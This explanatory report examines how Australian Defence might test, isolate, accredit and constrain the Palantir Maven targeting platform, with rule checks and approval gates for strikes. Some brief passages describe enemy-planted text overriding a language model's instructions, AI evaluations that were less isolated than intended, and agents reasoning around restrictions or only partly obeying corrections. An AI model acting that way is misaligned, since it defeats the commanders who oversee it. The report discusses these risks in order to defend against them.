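American guidance assumes that nobody can test an AI system exhaustively. The Department of Defense guidebook gives several reasons, including models' sensitivity to small changes in input and their dependence on training data. It recommends involving testers during development and using more test points than for ordinary equipment, because performance can change sharply between similar conditions. It also expects developers to integrate a model in stages, first in a digital simulation, then on prototype equipment and then on pre-production equipment.

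The American manual on operational testing sets out four collections of data:

- Training data, from which the model learns.
- Validation data, with which developers check and adjust the learning.
- Test data, which developers and testers share to measure the finished model.
- Independent test data, which testers withhold from the developers and which includes unfamiliar conditions and erroneous inputs.

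Australia could start building the independent data now. If a developer has seen the test images, it may tune its model to them, deliberately or not, and get a score the model won't match in operations. Palantir's field representatives help set up the Australian system, so Defence would have to keep the withheld images where those representatives couldn't see them.

Neither document gives a complete answer for Maven. The manual excludes generative AI until test procedures mature, and the guidebook leaves problems specific to generative AI to a future release, so neither covers much of the testing of Maven's language models. The Department of Defense's later *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) concerns systems that greatly reduce or remove the role of human operators, a description that only partly fits Maven. The manual requires testers to define what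 counts as an adequate test, but sets no general pass mark or sample size.

Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, argues that the Pentagon lacks tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. CNAS (2025) therefore recommends that programme offices, testers and operators keep revising the measures together. A model might score higher without being much more useful to analysts, for example by getting better at finding parked lorries, which they could already find easily.

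Guidance also needs people to carry it out, and the Pentagon's operational test office has only partly recovered from Hegseth's cuts. According to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), the test office had 45 authorised civilian positions by January 2026, down from 89 before the cuts. The number of programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year, for several reasons. GAO (2026) concluded that the staff cuts limit the depth and breadth of the office's oversight. Australia therefore shouldn't assume that the Americans have already tested whatever it buys. Defence would be wise to ask for the test results, including the model version, images and conditions used.

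It may not get them easily. Toh and Ayoub question whether even the Pentagon has the proprietary data it needs to monitor performance. The American manual and the British directive both rely on the contract to secure access to data and models.

### The stages that would supply the missing evidence

Defence hasn't published a plan for what follows the trial. The sequence below combines American and British guidance, the Scarlet Dragon exercises and the statistics above. It is a form of staged integration: connecting a system and enabling its functions in steps, each conditional on evidence from the one before. The numbers are examples, and Defence would have to choose its own based on how much harm an error could do.

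| Stage | What happens | Example of a pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| AI-off baseline | Teams run scenarios on Maven without AI | Repeat runs give similar times and error rates; every object on the map shows its source and age |
| Recorded data | A model processes recordings that its developers have never seen, and no user sees its output | No errors in 299 independent cases for each main condition |
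| Shadow mode | A model runs on real inputs, and testers record its output without letting anyone act on it | For three months, accuracy stays within five percentage points of the recorded-data result |
| Advisory use in exercises | Officers see recommendations, including some that testers have made wrong | Teams make fewer serious errors than without AI and reject at least 95 per cent of the wrong recommendations |
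| Limited live use | One unit uses one function for a task where staff can correct mistakes | Errors stay below a limit fixed in advance; the unit can return to AI-off working within minutes |

For imagery, Defence might find that neither any model nor the analysts can pass the recorded-data test. It could then require the model to match the analysts' baseline error rate. That would be a reasonable standard for a tool that helps analysts search, but a poor one for a tool whose output goes straight to a strike planner, because the analysts' own work normally goes through further checks.

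Recordings contain only the conditions that somebody chose to record, whereas shadow mode uses live inputs, which are affected by broken sensors, cloud, late reports and enemy deception. Testers often don't know what was really on the ground, but they can ask analysts to label a sample of the live images without seeing the model's output, then investigate where the labels and the output disagree. Somebody also has to copy the live data into the sandbox or connect the platform to a feed.

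The exercises test the officers and the software together, and precise numbers are harder to get from them. If testers plant 60 wrong recommendations and officers accept six, the measured acceptance rate is 10 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 21 per cent. Officers who know that some recommendations are deliberately wrong may also be more suspicious than on an ordinary night shift. Testers could reduce this effect by planting errors rarely, but the exercises would then take longer.

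Each function has to go through the stages separately. If Maven counted lorries in a depot correctly for months, that would be no evidence that it could choose which missile to fire, or summarise an intelligence report without inventing something.

The sequence weakens the case for a long AI-off trial. A recorded-data test needs no connection to an operational network and no user who sees the results, so Defence could run one on a second copy of Maven while officers kept using the first without AI. Isolation would protect operations equally well in both copies. Legal advice, the contract or a lack of accurately labelled images might delay the test, but caution wouldn't be a good reason to postpone it. If the trial runs for another year and Defence still hasn't tested a model on recorded data, critics will be right that it has spent time without getting the evidence it needs to decide about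 the AI.

### When a changed model needs a new test

Old test results can stop applying even when a developer retrains a model on the same data, because, as the Department of Defense manual on operational testing points out, separate training runs on identical inputs can produce different models. The manual requires programme managers to set the criteria that will trigger further testing after a system enters service. British and American guidance suggests several:

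- A new or retrained model. One purpose of the tests that Britain requires after an update is to catch "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses an old skill while learning a new one.
- A different computer or a compressed version of the model. A model that developers shrink to fit a smaller machine in a field headquarters may make different mistakes from the original.
- A new sensor or data feed. A sharper camera could confuse a model that had learned from blurred images.
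- A change in the environment. If the enemy repaints its vehicles or the unit moves to another region, accuracy can fall although nobody has touched the software.

The Pentagon's removal of Claude from Maven would fall under the first of these. According to CSIS, Palantir describes its software as model-agnostic, meaning it works with models from different companies. That makes a replacement easier to install, but the new model may summarise reports less faithfully or respond differently to the same question. Testers would have to start again with recorded data for every tool that uses the new model. They might not need to retest the computer vision separately, but they would need to test the combination, because the language model may draw conclusions from the vision model's detections. They would also need to test the combination after updating the vision model, because if it produces twice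 as many boxes, the language model may find patterns in the extra errors.

As with legal reviews, how much Defence retests could depend on the size of the change. Computers can repeat a recorded-data test in hours, so Defence could require one after every update. It would return the model to shadow mode after a larger change or an unexpected result. It would repeat the exercises when an update changed what officers see or how they should respond, for example if the software began to recommend one weapon where it had listed five.

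Test data becomes less useful with repeated use, because a company that learns after each update which images its model got wrong can raise its score without improving the model much in general. Testers can limit this by revealing only the overall result and adding new images, and the American manual calls for the independent data to grow over time. Testers also need to keep the previous model available. If a new version fails in use, a unit that can return to the old one the same day loses much less than one that has to work without AI.

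## What isolation protects and what changes on connection

If Defence wants a permanent targeting platform, it will eventually have to connect it, because the later test stages need live data and the platform would have to exchange data with the rest of the force. For now, isolation protects Defence's networks from faults in Maven and protects Maven from attacks through those networks. How well it does so depends on how Defence built the sandbox, which officials haven't described in detail.

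### How to build a military sandbox

Keeping test software away from live systems is ordinary good practice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2025), part of the government's Information Security Manual, require separate environments for development, testing, staging and production (the live system). GCSB's *Software Application Development*, from the equivalent New Zealand manual, explains that separation limits the spread of malicious code and makes faulty code less likely to go live.

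The separation may be physical, with each system on its own machines and cables, or logical, with software separating systems that share hardware. A configuration error can join logically separate systems. Georgia Technology Authority's *Separate Production and Development Environments*, a standard for a US state's civilian computers, allows either kind, but requires different log-on procedures and passwords for the two environments and a set procedure for moving software between them. Major General Vagg's "not plugged into" suggests physical separation, though he may not have meant it that precisely.

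A military sandbox combines several measures, and each leaves some harms untouched.

| Measure | What it helps prevent | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts | A password stolen in the trial opening a live system | A trial user misusing what they are entitled to see |
| Separate storage | Trial software overwriting live records | Theft of real data that staff have copied in |
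| No route to live networks | Malicious code spreading; a practice order reaching a real unit | Malicious code arriving on a disk |
| Controlled import and export | Infected files coming in, or secret ones going out, unnoticed | An officer remembering a location and repeating it elsewhere |
| Logging | Misuse going undiscovered | The misuse itself |
| Limits on supplier access | Company staff seeing or changing more than their job requires | Flaws already in the software on delivery |

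Import and export take the most daily effort because officers keep wanting new data. One person might copy each file to a disk and scan it on a computer that belongs to neither network, and a second person would then approve and record the transfer. For a continuous feed, a force can install a data diode, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction. The sandbox can then receive live data but can't send secrets or orders back, though a malicious file can still come in.

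Supplier access is hard to control because a Palantir engineer who brings in a laptop or a software update creates a route into the sandbox that network diagrams don't show. Defence can require visiting engineers to use Defence laptops and temporary accounts, and can record what they change.

Testers should also try to break the isolation instead of trusting the design. Several AI evaluations in 2026 were less isolated than their operators intended, though those involved running AI agents, not a platform with its AI off. Defence would need to repeat these attempts before switching on any Maven function that lets a language model use other tools.

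### Synthetic or real data

Testers can fill the sandbox with synthetic data, which people or programs invent to resemble the real thing, so a leak can't give away a real unit's position. Defence did this with OneDefence Data, a platform for storing and analysing data from across the department. iTnews' *Defence pushes back data platform's 'minimum viable capability' delivery* reports that Chris Crozier, then the chief information officer, told a Senate hearing the platform was taking in only synthetic data while staff tested it. Its first users would work in military health, and he didn't want to load live patient data until the department had proved the technology.

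Crozier also described the platform as "in production" for protected and secret information. So Defence had installed OneDefence Data in its live environment but was holding back the live data. A military can also load real intelligence into a platform that has no outside connection, so the word "sandbox" doesn't show whether the Maven trial uses real data.

Synthetic data contains only the faults that its makers thought of. Suppose 8 per cent of real ship-position reports arrive late, and testers delay a random 8 per cent of their synthetic reports to match. The chance that five reports in a row from one ship are late is then $0.08^5$, or about three in a million. But a real satellite link can fail and delay every report from a ship for an hour. The averages would match, but officers in the trial would almost never see a ship's position stop updating on the map while the ship kept moving.

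Recordings from past exercises keep the gaps and duplicates of real feeds without exposing current operations, but they can still reveal what a force's sensors can detect.

Ukraine chose real data for the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment where Ukrainian companies train and test AI for defence against drones. According to Ticong (2026), in *Palantir Helps Ukraine Turn Battlefield Data Into Drone Intercepts*, it holds visual and thermal images that the armed forces collected of Shahed-type attack drones in combat. Palantir supplies the software, and only Ukrainian firms that pass security and compliance checks get access. Ukrainian commanders estimate that Russia can build more than 400 of these drones a day, so developers have little time to discover that a model works only on clean synthetic images.

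Such a collection is an obvious target. Russian spies who copied the images might learn what Ukrainian sensors can see at night and how to hide from them. If they could alter the images, they might cause models trained on them to miss a particular kind of drone. Isolation wouldn't contain that damage, because the Dataroom is meant to produce models for use outside it. Vetting reduces the danger, but every approved company adds employees who could leak something.

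Australia's manual allows live data in a test environment only if it is at least as secure as the live one. If Defence loads secret intelligence into the Maven sandbox, it has to guard the sandbox like a secret network, which makes the trial slower and more expensive. It could avoid much of that delay and expense by using synthetic data to train staff and check permissions. Testers could then use real recordings only on a smaller, better-guarded copy, to measure how well the platform handles bad data.

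### What changes on connection

Staff choose the data in a sandbox, but on a live network some of it comes from the enemy, who may broadcast a false ship position or send a file designed to exploit a flaw in the program that opens it. Live feeds also stop without warning, and a platform that handled a clean recording may then show old positions as current.

Permissions become more complicated too. A trial might have 30 users with the same clearance, whereas a connected platform could have thousands from several countries. Each should see only what their clearance and job allow. One method, attribute-based access control, compares labels on the data, such as "secret, Australians only", with facts about the user, such as clearance, nationality and role. This works only if the data is labelled correctly.

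Every link to another system is a way in and a way out. The US Army's new battlefield command platform, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), brings together more than 40 applications, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. If every pair of 40 applications exchanged data directly, there would be 780 links to secure. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes how NGC2 instead feeds its applications from a common data layer. Connecting 40 applications to that layer takes only 40 links, but a mistake in its permissions can expose everything at once.

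Australia may also share data with its allies through Project Arcadia, a US-led effort to combine military data from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) into one battlefield picture. iTnews reports that members have committed to using it as core infrastructure for AI and command data, but Defence hasn't explained how far Australia will take part. If a permanent successor to the Maven trial fed into Arcadia, a permission error in either Australia or the United States could expose the other's secrets.

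Connection also makes software updates more urgent. While a platform is isolated, few attackers can reach it, so Defence can delay updates. Once it is connected, a known flaw is dangerous until somebody fixes it. But each fix is new code from outside and may break a feed or change what users see.

The ability to send orders adds the most risk. While Maven can't send anything out, a wrong coordinate misleads only the people in the trial. *Foundation for Modern Mission Command* (2026), from the planning-software company Onebrief, describes how targeting data and fire plans will move from the company's product into the Army's dedicated weapons systems. An intruder in a platform with such links could read secrets, and might also move a strike by a kilometre by changing one digit in a grid reference.

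Defence doesn't have to make all these changes at once. It could apply staged integration to the network instead of the AI. With a data diode, officers in the trial could watch live data for months before the platform could send any orders.

### Accreditation and what an IRAP assessment certifies

Before a system can join a military network, an assessor must examine its security measures and report on them. An authorising officer in the organisation that will use the system then decides whether the remaining security risks are acceptable. This formal decision is called accreditation, or "authorisation" in current Australian documents.

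Many Australian assessors belong to the InfoSec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP). They are security professionals whom the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) endorses but doesn't employ. ASD's *IRAP policy and procedures* (2020, updated June 2026) requires them to assess cloud services, outsourced IT services and gateways for information up to SECRET. Software on Defence's own servers doesn't obviously fall into any of these groups, so it isn't clear whether the Maven trial needed an IRAP assessment.

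Assessors check that a security measure exists and test whether it works. The Australian Signals Directorate's *IRAP Common Assessment Framework* (2025) gives the example of an organisation that has supposedly disabled an old web browser. The assessor clicks on the icon and is told the browser is blocked, but then opens it through another menu and marks the measure "ineffective". An assessor who can't get enough access to judge a measure marks it "no visibility", which an authorising officer may treat as a failure. That could matter for a foreign product whose maker keeps part of its design secret.

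An IRAP assessment does not certify a system, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2024) notes that a completed assessment does not imply that the system is compliant or "secure".

An assessment also covers only the parts of a system inside an agreed boundary. The one Palantir passed in November 2025 covered Foundry and AIP, its general data and AI products, according to Tran, and it was at the PROTECTED level, which is below SECRET. Even if Maven shares code with those products, Defence would have to examine its own accounts, feeds and links. The framework describes layers of assessment, one each for the cloud provider, the software company and the government agency. None of them tests whether Maven plots a ship's position correctly or whether a model can distinguish a launcher from a lorry.

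Security evidence goes out of date as well. Vikash explains in *Is IRAP a certification* that the government expects cloud providers to have been assessed within the previous 24 months. In iTnews' *Defence pauses battle system project with Elbit Systems*, the chief of army, Rick Burr, says he withdrew a battle management system from operational units in May 2021 because the version in use had only provisional accreditation, which was about to expire, and its security patches had fallen behind. The patches had fallen behind partly because the supplier, Elbit, expected a newer version to replace it, and the newer version hadn't met its contracted specifications.

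Earlier versions of the same system had received full accreditation in 2014, 2017 and 2018, so past accreditation didn't protect its users. Defence could switch them to Danish software because it already used that software elsewhere and had begun looking at alternatives late the year before. It planned to keep the Elbit system in training schools. If Defence connected Maven, it would need a similar substitute ready in case Maven's accreditation lapsed.

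### The US Army's "very high risk" memo

NGC2 is the best-documented recent case of a force connecting a command platform before it had resolved questions about the platform's security. In July 2025 the US Army awarded Anduril, which makes drones and military software, a contract worth about US$100 million to build a prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. Anduril said that eight weeks later the prototype was working in a field test.

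On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, signed a memo saying that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". The news site Breaking Defense reported the memo first. Reuters also saw it, and its report, carried in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), describes several failures:

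- Any authorised user could open all the applications and data, whatever their clearance or need.
- The platform kept no log of what users did.
- It hosted outside applications that the Army hadn't assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

Chiulli wrote in the memo that "we cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," and warned that an adversary could gain lasting access undetected. Chiulli also criticised a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*). In the same month, Anduril publicised an exercise in which soldiers used its software to fire 26 live howitzer missions. NGC2 was therefore helping to fire real weapons, though only on a practice range.

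Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with its concerns. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process that had helped the Army rank and reduce the weaknesses. None of these replies contradicts the findings. Anduril was describing work done after the memo, and Palantir was speaking only about its own product. The press accounts don't attribute the failures in permissions and logging to any one company.

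The Army kept testing, with monthly exercises until March 2026. At a conference after the memo, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's command networks, said the Army still wanted to achieve attribute-based access control, according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in December Congress was considering a bill to withhold half of the programme's funding until it had enough proof that the system worked.

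Checks on outside applications seem to have become stricter. Onebrief says that it had to submit software scans and code tests, that independent reviewers examined the results, and that an authorising official then approved the product before it could enter NGC2. The company is advertising its own approval, but the procedure it describes is the one Chiulli had found missing.

By the summer of 2026 the Army was describing security as continuous. In July it tried NGC2 in a ten-day exercise with about 10,000 participants at Fort Irwin, California, according to *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale* (Terrill, 2026). Officials told Axios that every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the platform, and that security teams keep scanning it while soldiers use it. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour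 in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators looked for signs of an attack. Axios doesn't report what they found. Quarantine limits the spread of an attack, but a false alarm could take away a tool that soldiers need in battle.

All this comes from officials responsible for the programme, and there is less independent evidence. According to GAO, the Army test command praised progress across the platform in its evaluation of an exercise in early 2026 but left a review of system vulnerabilities to future tests. No new risk rating has surfaced, so outsiders can't tell how far the risk has fallen since the memo. The Army nonetheless began giving III Armored Corps a baseline version in September 2026, making it the first unit to replace an older network with NGC2 under a new fielding process, according to *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence,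 2026).

### Fixing security before or during use

Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands one of the divisions testing NGC2, argues against leaving security until the end. He told reporters that if the Army had built the whole platform and then taken it apart to scan it, "it would take forever." Zach Kramer of Anduril made a similar argument about the software as a whole in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025), saying the company wasn't waiting for a perfect system before rolling it out.

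A single inspection at the end is a poor method, but that doesn't justify skipping basic checks at the start. A tester could have found the worst failure described in the memo with two accounts, one with high clearance and one with low. The tester would save a secret file from the first account, try to open it from the second, and then look for the attempt in the log. This test doesn't require a live network or an artillery battery, and Australian testers can run it now in the Maven sandbox, using an invented file with the AI turned off.

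Other faults appear only when soldiers use the software in realistic conditions, so a sandbox in an office would probably miss them. An early version of the NGC2 tablet required troops to keep typing long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles, until commanders pushed the vendors to change it. This was also a security problem, because people who can't log in quickly tend to share passwords or leave devices unlocked. At Fort Irwin, some soldiers lost access to parts of the platform when connections failed, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup.

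But field use doesn't require an operational network. Defence could take the sandbox on exercise, with tablets and radios on a separate network that carries only exercise data, and find problems like these without exposing live intelligence.

Delay also carries risks. Dan Driscoll, the secretary of the Army, has said that the biggest risk to national security is "not moving fast enough". The Army moved quickly, going from a contract to a division-sized prototype in about a year, and there is no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaws during that time.

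But patching a flaw later doesn't recover files copied while it was open, or necessarily remove an intruder who has already created an account. Without logs, investigators may be unable to tell whether there was an intruder. Since NGC2 kept no record of users' actions when Chiulli reviewed it, the Army may never know who looked at what in its first weeks. Defence could reasonably connect Maven with a slow map or an awkward menu and improve them in use, but it should have working permissions and logs before connecting the first live feed.

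## How fixed rules and approval gates limit an AI-enabled system

Fixed rules, such as permissions, can limit a platform whatever its AI recommends. Others can block a strike near a hospital, reject a request based on an old image or cancel an approval after five minutes. Defence would need such rules before it let an AI function influence live targeting, and it could build and test most of them with the AI off. They are much easier to test than a model, but they can only check recorded information.

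### How a fixed rule differs from a model

A fixed rule might read "block any strike within 500 metres of a listed hospital". Testers can try it at 499, 500 and 501 metres, and anyone who reads the rule can predict what it will do at any other distance. A model's behaviour comes from training instead. It may combine millions of numbers to label a shape as a missile launcher, and no engineer can list all the images that would change the label. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a US congressional hearing in September 2026 that small changes in input can lead statistical AI to produce substantially different outputs (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

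Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get two different answers. A computer-vision model will usually give the same labels for exactly the same image file, but that doesn't help a commander much because a drone never films a scene in exactly the same way twice. A fixed rule is more useful because it is repeatable and people can also read it and predict its results.

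Defence Connect's *Artificial intelligence in the defence context* points out that a weapon may run deterministic code whose fixed rules came from training a model. For example, training might produce a table of radar signals that the weapon treats as hostile. The weapon would apply the table identically every time, but there might be nobody who could explain why a particular signal was in it. A buyer therefore needs to ask where the rules came from as well as whether the software is deterministic.

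### Separating the recommendation from the order

A cautious design divides the work into four parts. The model proposes a target or a weapon, and ordinary software checks the proposal against fixed rules. An authorised person then approves or rejects it. A separate program sends the order only if it has a valid approval. Defence hasn't said how far its copy of Maven follows this design.

The model should have no password or network route that reaches the weapons, so that an enemy who manipulates it can only make it produce a bad proposal. Telling a language model "never propose a strike near a hospital" gives much weaker protection, because the model may misapply the instruction, or a document planted by the enemy may contain text that overrides it. Sahoo (2026) similarly argues in *The Controllability Trap*, a preprint from March, that restrictions on AI agents, which plan and use software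 tools by themselves, should come from software outside the agent, so that it can't reason its way around them.

### The main controls

The rule checker and the program that sends orders can apply several controls:

- Permissions can limit who approves a record as well as who reads it. For example, they can prevent the analyst who confirmed a target from approving the strike on it.
- A list of allowed actions names everything a program may do and blocks the rest. A language model might be able to search reports and write drafts, for instance, but not edit the target list. This is safer than listing forbidden actions, because nobody can think of every harmful one.
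- Required data fields hold up a request until it contains certain information, such as coordinates, the time of the image and the name of the analyst who confirmed the target.
- Geographic limits block requests outside a unit's assigned area. No-strike lists do the same for protected sites such as hospitals.
- Time limits make an approval lapse if nobody uses it soon enough.
- Logs record each input, rule result and decision, along with the version of the model.
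- A stop function halts one AI function, or every order that hasn't yet gone out.

Designers also have to decide what happens when a check can't run. If the no-strike database goes offline, the software can block all strikes until the database is back or let them through unchecked. Blocking is the better default for a planned attack. For a ship defending itself against an incoming missile, blocking its defensive fire could get the crew killed, so the ship would need its own copy of the database.

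Logs are useful only if somebody can interpret them. Turillazzi, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces*, warns that auditing becomes "aspirational rather than real" if Defence lacks its own technical staff. If only Palantir's engineers could explain a log from Maven, Defence would depend on the company to investigate its own product.

### A strike request from detection to order

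Suppose an Australian headquarters is looking for enemy missile launchers. A drone photographs a clearing at 10:00, and at 10:02 a model marks a vehicle there as a launcher. An analyst confirms the label at 10:04, and an operator chooses a missile from a ranked list. The rule checker runs at 10:05.

A clinic is 900 metres from the vehicle. The missile could cause harm up to 300 metres from where it lands, and the vehicle's recorded position could be wrong by 50 metres. The rule therefore requires at least 350 metres between the recorded position and any protected site, so the request passes.

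At the approval gate, the commander sees the complete request and approves it at 10:07. The approval covers one vehicle, one position and one missile, and it lapses at 10:12. While the firing unit is getting ready, a new drone image arrives. It was taken at 10:08 and shows that the vehicle is now 250 metres from the clinic. The program that sends orders runs every check again at 10:09.

| Check | Requirement | Result at 10:05 | Result at 10:09 |
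|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | Every field filled, including the analyst who confirmed the latest image | Pass | Fail: no analyst has confirmed the new image |
| Age of image | No more than 15 minutes | Pass: 5 minutes | Pass: 1 minute |
| Assigned area | Vehicle inside the boundary | Pass | Pass |
| No-strike list | At least 350 metres from a protected site | Pass: 900 metres | Fail: 250 metres |
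| Weapon | On the list that this unit may use | Pass | Pass |
| Approval | Less than 5 minutes old; vehicle within 50 metres of the approved position | Not yet given | Fail: vehicle has moved 650 metres |

The program cancels the order and alerts the commander and the firing unit. It shouldn't offer the commander a button that extends the old approval to the new position, because that approval was for a strike 900 metres from a clinic. The operator can wait for the vehicle to move on or submit a new request with a smaller weapon. A weapon with a 150-metre danger radius would need only 200 metres of separation, so the request could pass once an analyst confirmed the new image. The commander would then have to decide again.

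The rule allows the vehicle to move up to 50 metres before the strike needs new approval. If every change of a metre cancelled the approval, officers would have to approve the same strike repeatedly. The program has to compare each new position with the approved one. If it used the previous position instead, the vehicle could move 40 metres at a time all the way to the clinic without cancelling the approval.

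If the new image never arrives, the old one is nine minutes old at 10:09 and still within the 15-minute limit, but a launcher driving at 30 kilometres an hour could be 4.5 kilometres away. A one-minute limit would cut that distance to 500 metres, though a drone would have to watch the vehicle almost continuously. If the vehicle moves after launch, the stop function helps only if the missile can accept new instructions in flight. Defence should therefore run the last check as close to the launch as it can.

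### What rules can't verify

In the example, the required-fields check confirms that an analyst's name is in the box. If the vehicle had really been a mobile crane, every check at 10:05 would have given the same result. Requiring two sources would help, but both might come from the same drone video. Software can detect this by comparing the video's reference numbers, but it would miss a written report whose author had watched the video without citing it.

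A no-strike check repeats any errors in its list. It would have protected the school in Minab, which American missiles hit on the first day of the Iran war, only if somebody had listed the building as a school. Military Times cites a Reuters finding that the school had its own website, but the check can't use public information until somebody adds it to the list.

A different fixed rule might have caught the outdated record without any AI. It would block a target if nobody had reviewed its classification in the previous two years. But staff short of time could satisfy that rule by changing the review date without looking at a new image.

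Even with a correct entry for the school, a 350-metre limit around it would also have blocked strikes on much of the naval installation less than 100 yards away. Some lawful targets are close to schools, so commanders need a way to override the limit. The software can send such cases to a more senior officer and require a written reason. Defence should also count how many override requests are made and how many officers grant, because the limit provides little protection if they grant nearly all of them.

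Fixed rules also don't correct the judgements they are based on, so a system can apply a bad judgement consistently. At the same hearing, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that if commanders accept a certain level of civilian harm, the machine works within that decision. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, warned that AI wouldn't correct a system built on the assumption that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target.

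### Where to place the approval gate

A person asked to approve a complete strike request can reject it, but may not know what the model left out. The model might have missed a launcher elsewhere, or ranked a safer weapon too low for anyone to notice. Moving the approval gate to a different point in the process changes what the person can still influence.

| Position of the gate | What the person can decide | Main weakness |
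|---|---|---|
| Before the search | Where the system looks, what it looks for and which weapons it may propose | Nobody can foresee every situation |
| After a detection | Whether the object is a valid target | Software may choose the weapon and timing later |
| When the request is complete | Whether the target, weapon, timing and expected harm are acceptable together | Better options may never have appeared |
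| At weapon release | Whether to fire | There may be little time and few alternatives |

Rozouvan reports an example that a Palantir representative gave Janes, in which the approval gate is at weapon release. Palantir's platform sends a message over Link 16, a military data link, to an aircraft's fire control computer. The pilot then only needs to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. The pilot can refuse, but may have no good reason to do so if they know only what the message and the aircraft's sensors show.

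The public account of the example doesn't establish whether a commander had already approved the target, so the pilot may be providing a second check or making the only human decision after the software has done most of the targeting work. The account also comes from the company selling the product. Polly Scully, Palantir's UK defence lead, told Janes that a person remains involved and that the military can choose how far to automate targeting within legal limits. A buyer can therefore specify the approval gates it wants, and Defence could include them in the requirements it is writing during the Maven trial.

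Tests of the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed combat aircraft developed in Australia, also required human approval before weapon release, but people made earlier decisions as well. According to Portal Obronny's *Canberra kusi Berlin dronami bojowymi MQ-28A Ghost Bat*, the operator in an air-to-air missile test in late 2025 gave just four commands: orders to take off, set up a patrol and intercept, and permission to fire. Portfolio's *Megtörtént a nagy áttörés az amerikai teszten* (2026) reports that in a later test with a glide bomb, software flew the aircraft while an operator on the ground kept final approval for release. That bomb is for fixed targets, which staff can often study before take-off, whereas an operator in an air battle may have only seconds to decide.

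Approval gates also need staff and communications. Portfolio notes that if each aircraft needs a dedicated supervisor on the ground, the work has merely moved there from the cockpit. An enemy could jam the link to the operator. An aircraft that can't fire without permission would then be safer for civilians but less useful in battle, and a force has to decide beforehand which matters more to it.

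Military writers often describe a person as "in the loop" if the system cannot act without their approval, and "on the loop" if it carries on unless they intervene. The Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS) at the US National Defense University adds a person "near the loop", who influences the system's goals and thresholds, and argues that the three roles work best in combination. For the launcher, a commander could set the search area in advance, approve the strike and still be able to call it off afterwards.

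### Building a commander's intent into the software

In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano argue that a final veto comes too late. By the time a person sees a proposed strike, algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave few choices. Requiring approval at every earlier step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. They propose translating the commander's intent into constraints and weightings that shape the software's decisions throughout.

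They describe the system's behaviour as a spectrum, $A(f)$, where $f$ is how often something changes. Slow parts include the commander's intent and policy limits, while fast parts include reactions to local conditions. A weighting function, $W(f)$, strengthens or weakens each part according to the mission and its risks. Applying it to $A(f)$ gives the system's actual behaviour, $S(f)$. For example, the order "keep the bridge intact" might remain in force all day while a drone changes its route every few seconds to avoid jamming.

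The mathematics is closer to an analogy than a design. The article reports no test and doesn't explain how to measure a frequency of behaviour or convert an order into a weighting. It also defines $S(f)$ inconsistently, as the resulting behaviour in the main text and as "supervisory constraints" in the diagram's caption.

A planning program can apply a rule as a constraint, which removes any option that breaks the rule, or as a weighting, which only lowers the option's score. Suppose the program values a strike at 8 but subtracts 5 because it would damage a bridge. The resulting score of 3 still beats a strike worth 2 that leaves the bridge intact, so the program recommends the first strike. A constraint would have removed that option whatever its value. Weightings suit preferences, such as saving fuel, but legal limits and no-strike sites need constraints.

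The proposal leaves more room for approval gates than its opening suggests. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, had called for immediate human approval of target designation and engagement. They accepted that this could cause delay but argued that the extra time allows better judgement. A month before the Breaking Defense article, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, still included mandatory human checkpoints at set levels of escalation and logs that investigators could audit. The sensible reading is that a commander's limits should shape the options early and a person should still approve the strike.

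### Measuring control during use

Rules and gates are usually either present or absent, whereas Sahoo's preprint treats human control as a quantity that can rise and fall during a mission. It proposes a Control Quality Score, which is the lowest of six measures between 0 and 1:

$$\text{CQS} = \min(n_1, n_2, n_3, n_4, n_5, n_6)$$

Three measures cover whether an agent interprets orders as the operator meant them, how much it changes when corrected, and how closely its assessments match the operator's. Three others cover how much of its budget for irreversible actions remains, how recently the operator checked its state, and what share of a group responds properly. Using the lowest figure keeps a good result on one measure from hiding a bad result on another.

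As the score falls, outside software restricts the agent. Below 0.6, the agent may take only reversible actions, and below 0.4 it needs permission for each action. Below 0.2, it enters a safe state, for example by returning to base. Agents must also check in with the operator at regular intervals, and one that misses a check-in loses the ability to take irreversible actions.

Sahoo illustrates this with eight surveillance drones watching a river crossing. After 23 minutes an enemy feeds in false sensor data, and the score drops from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells the drones to ignore the false target, but one shifts only 40 per cent of its sensor time away. The score falls to 0.58, and the software limits all eight drones to reversible actions until the commander resets that drone's assessments.

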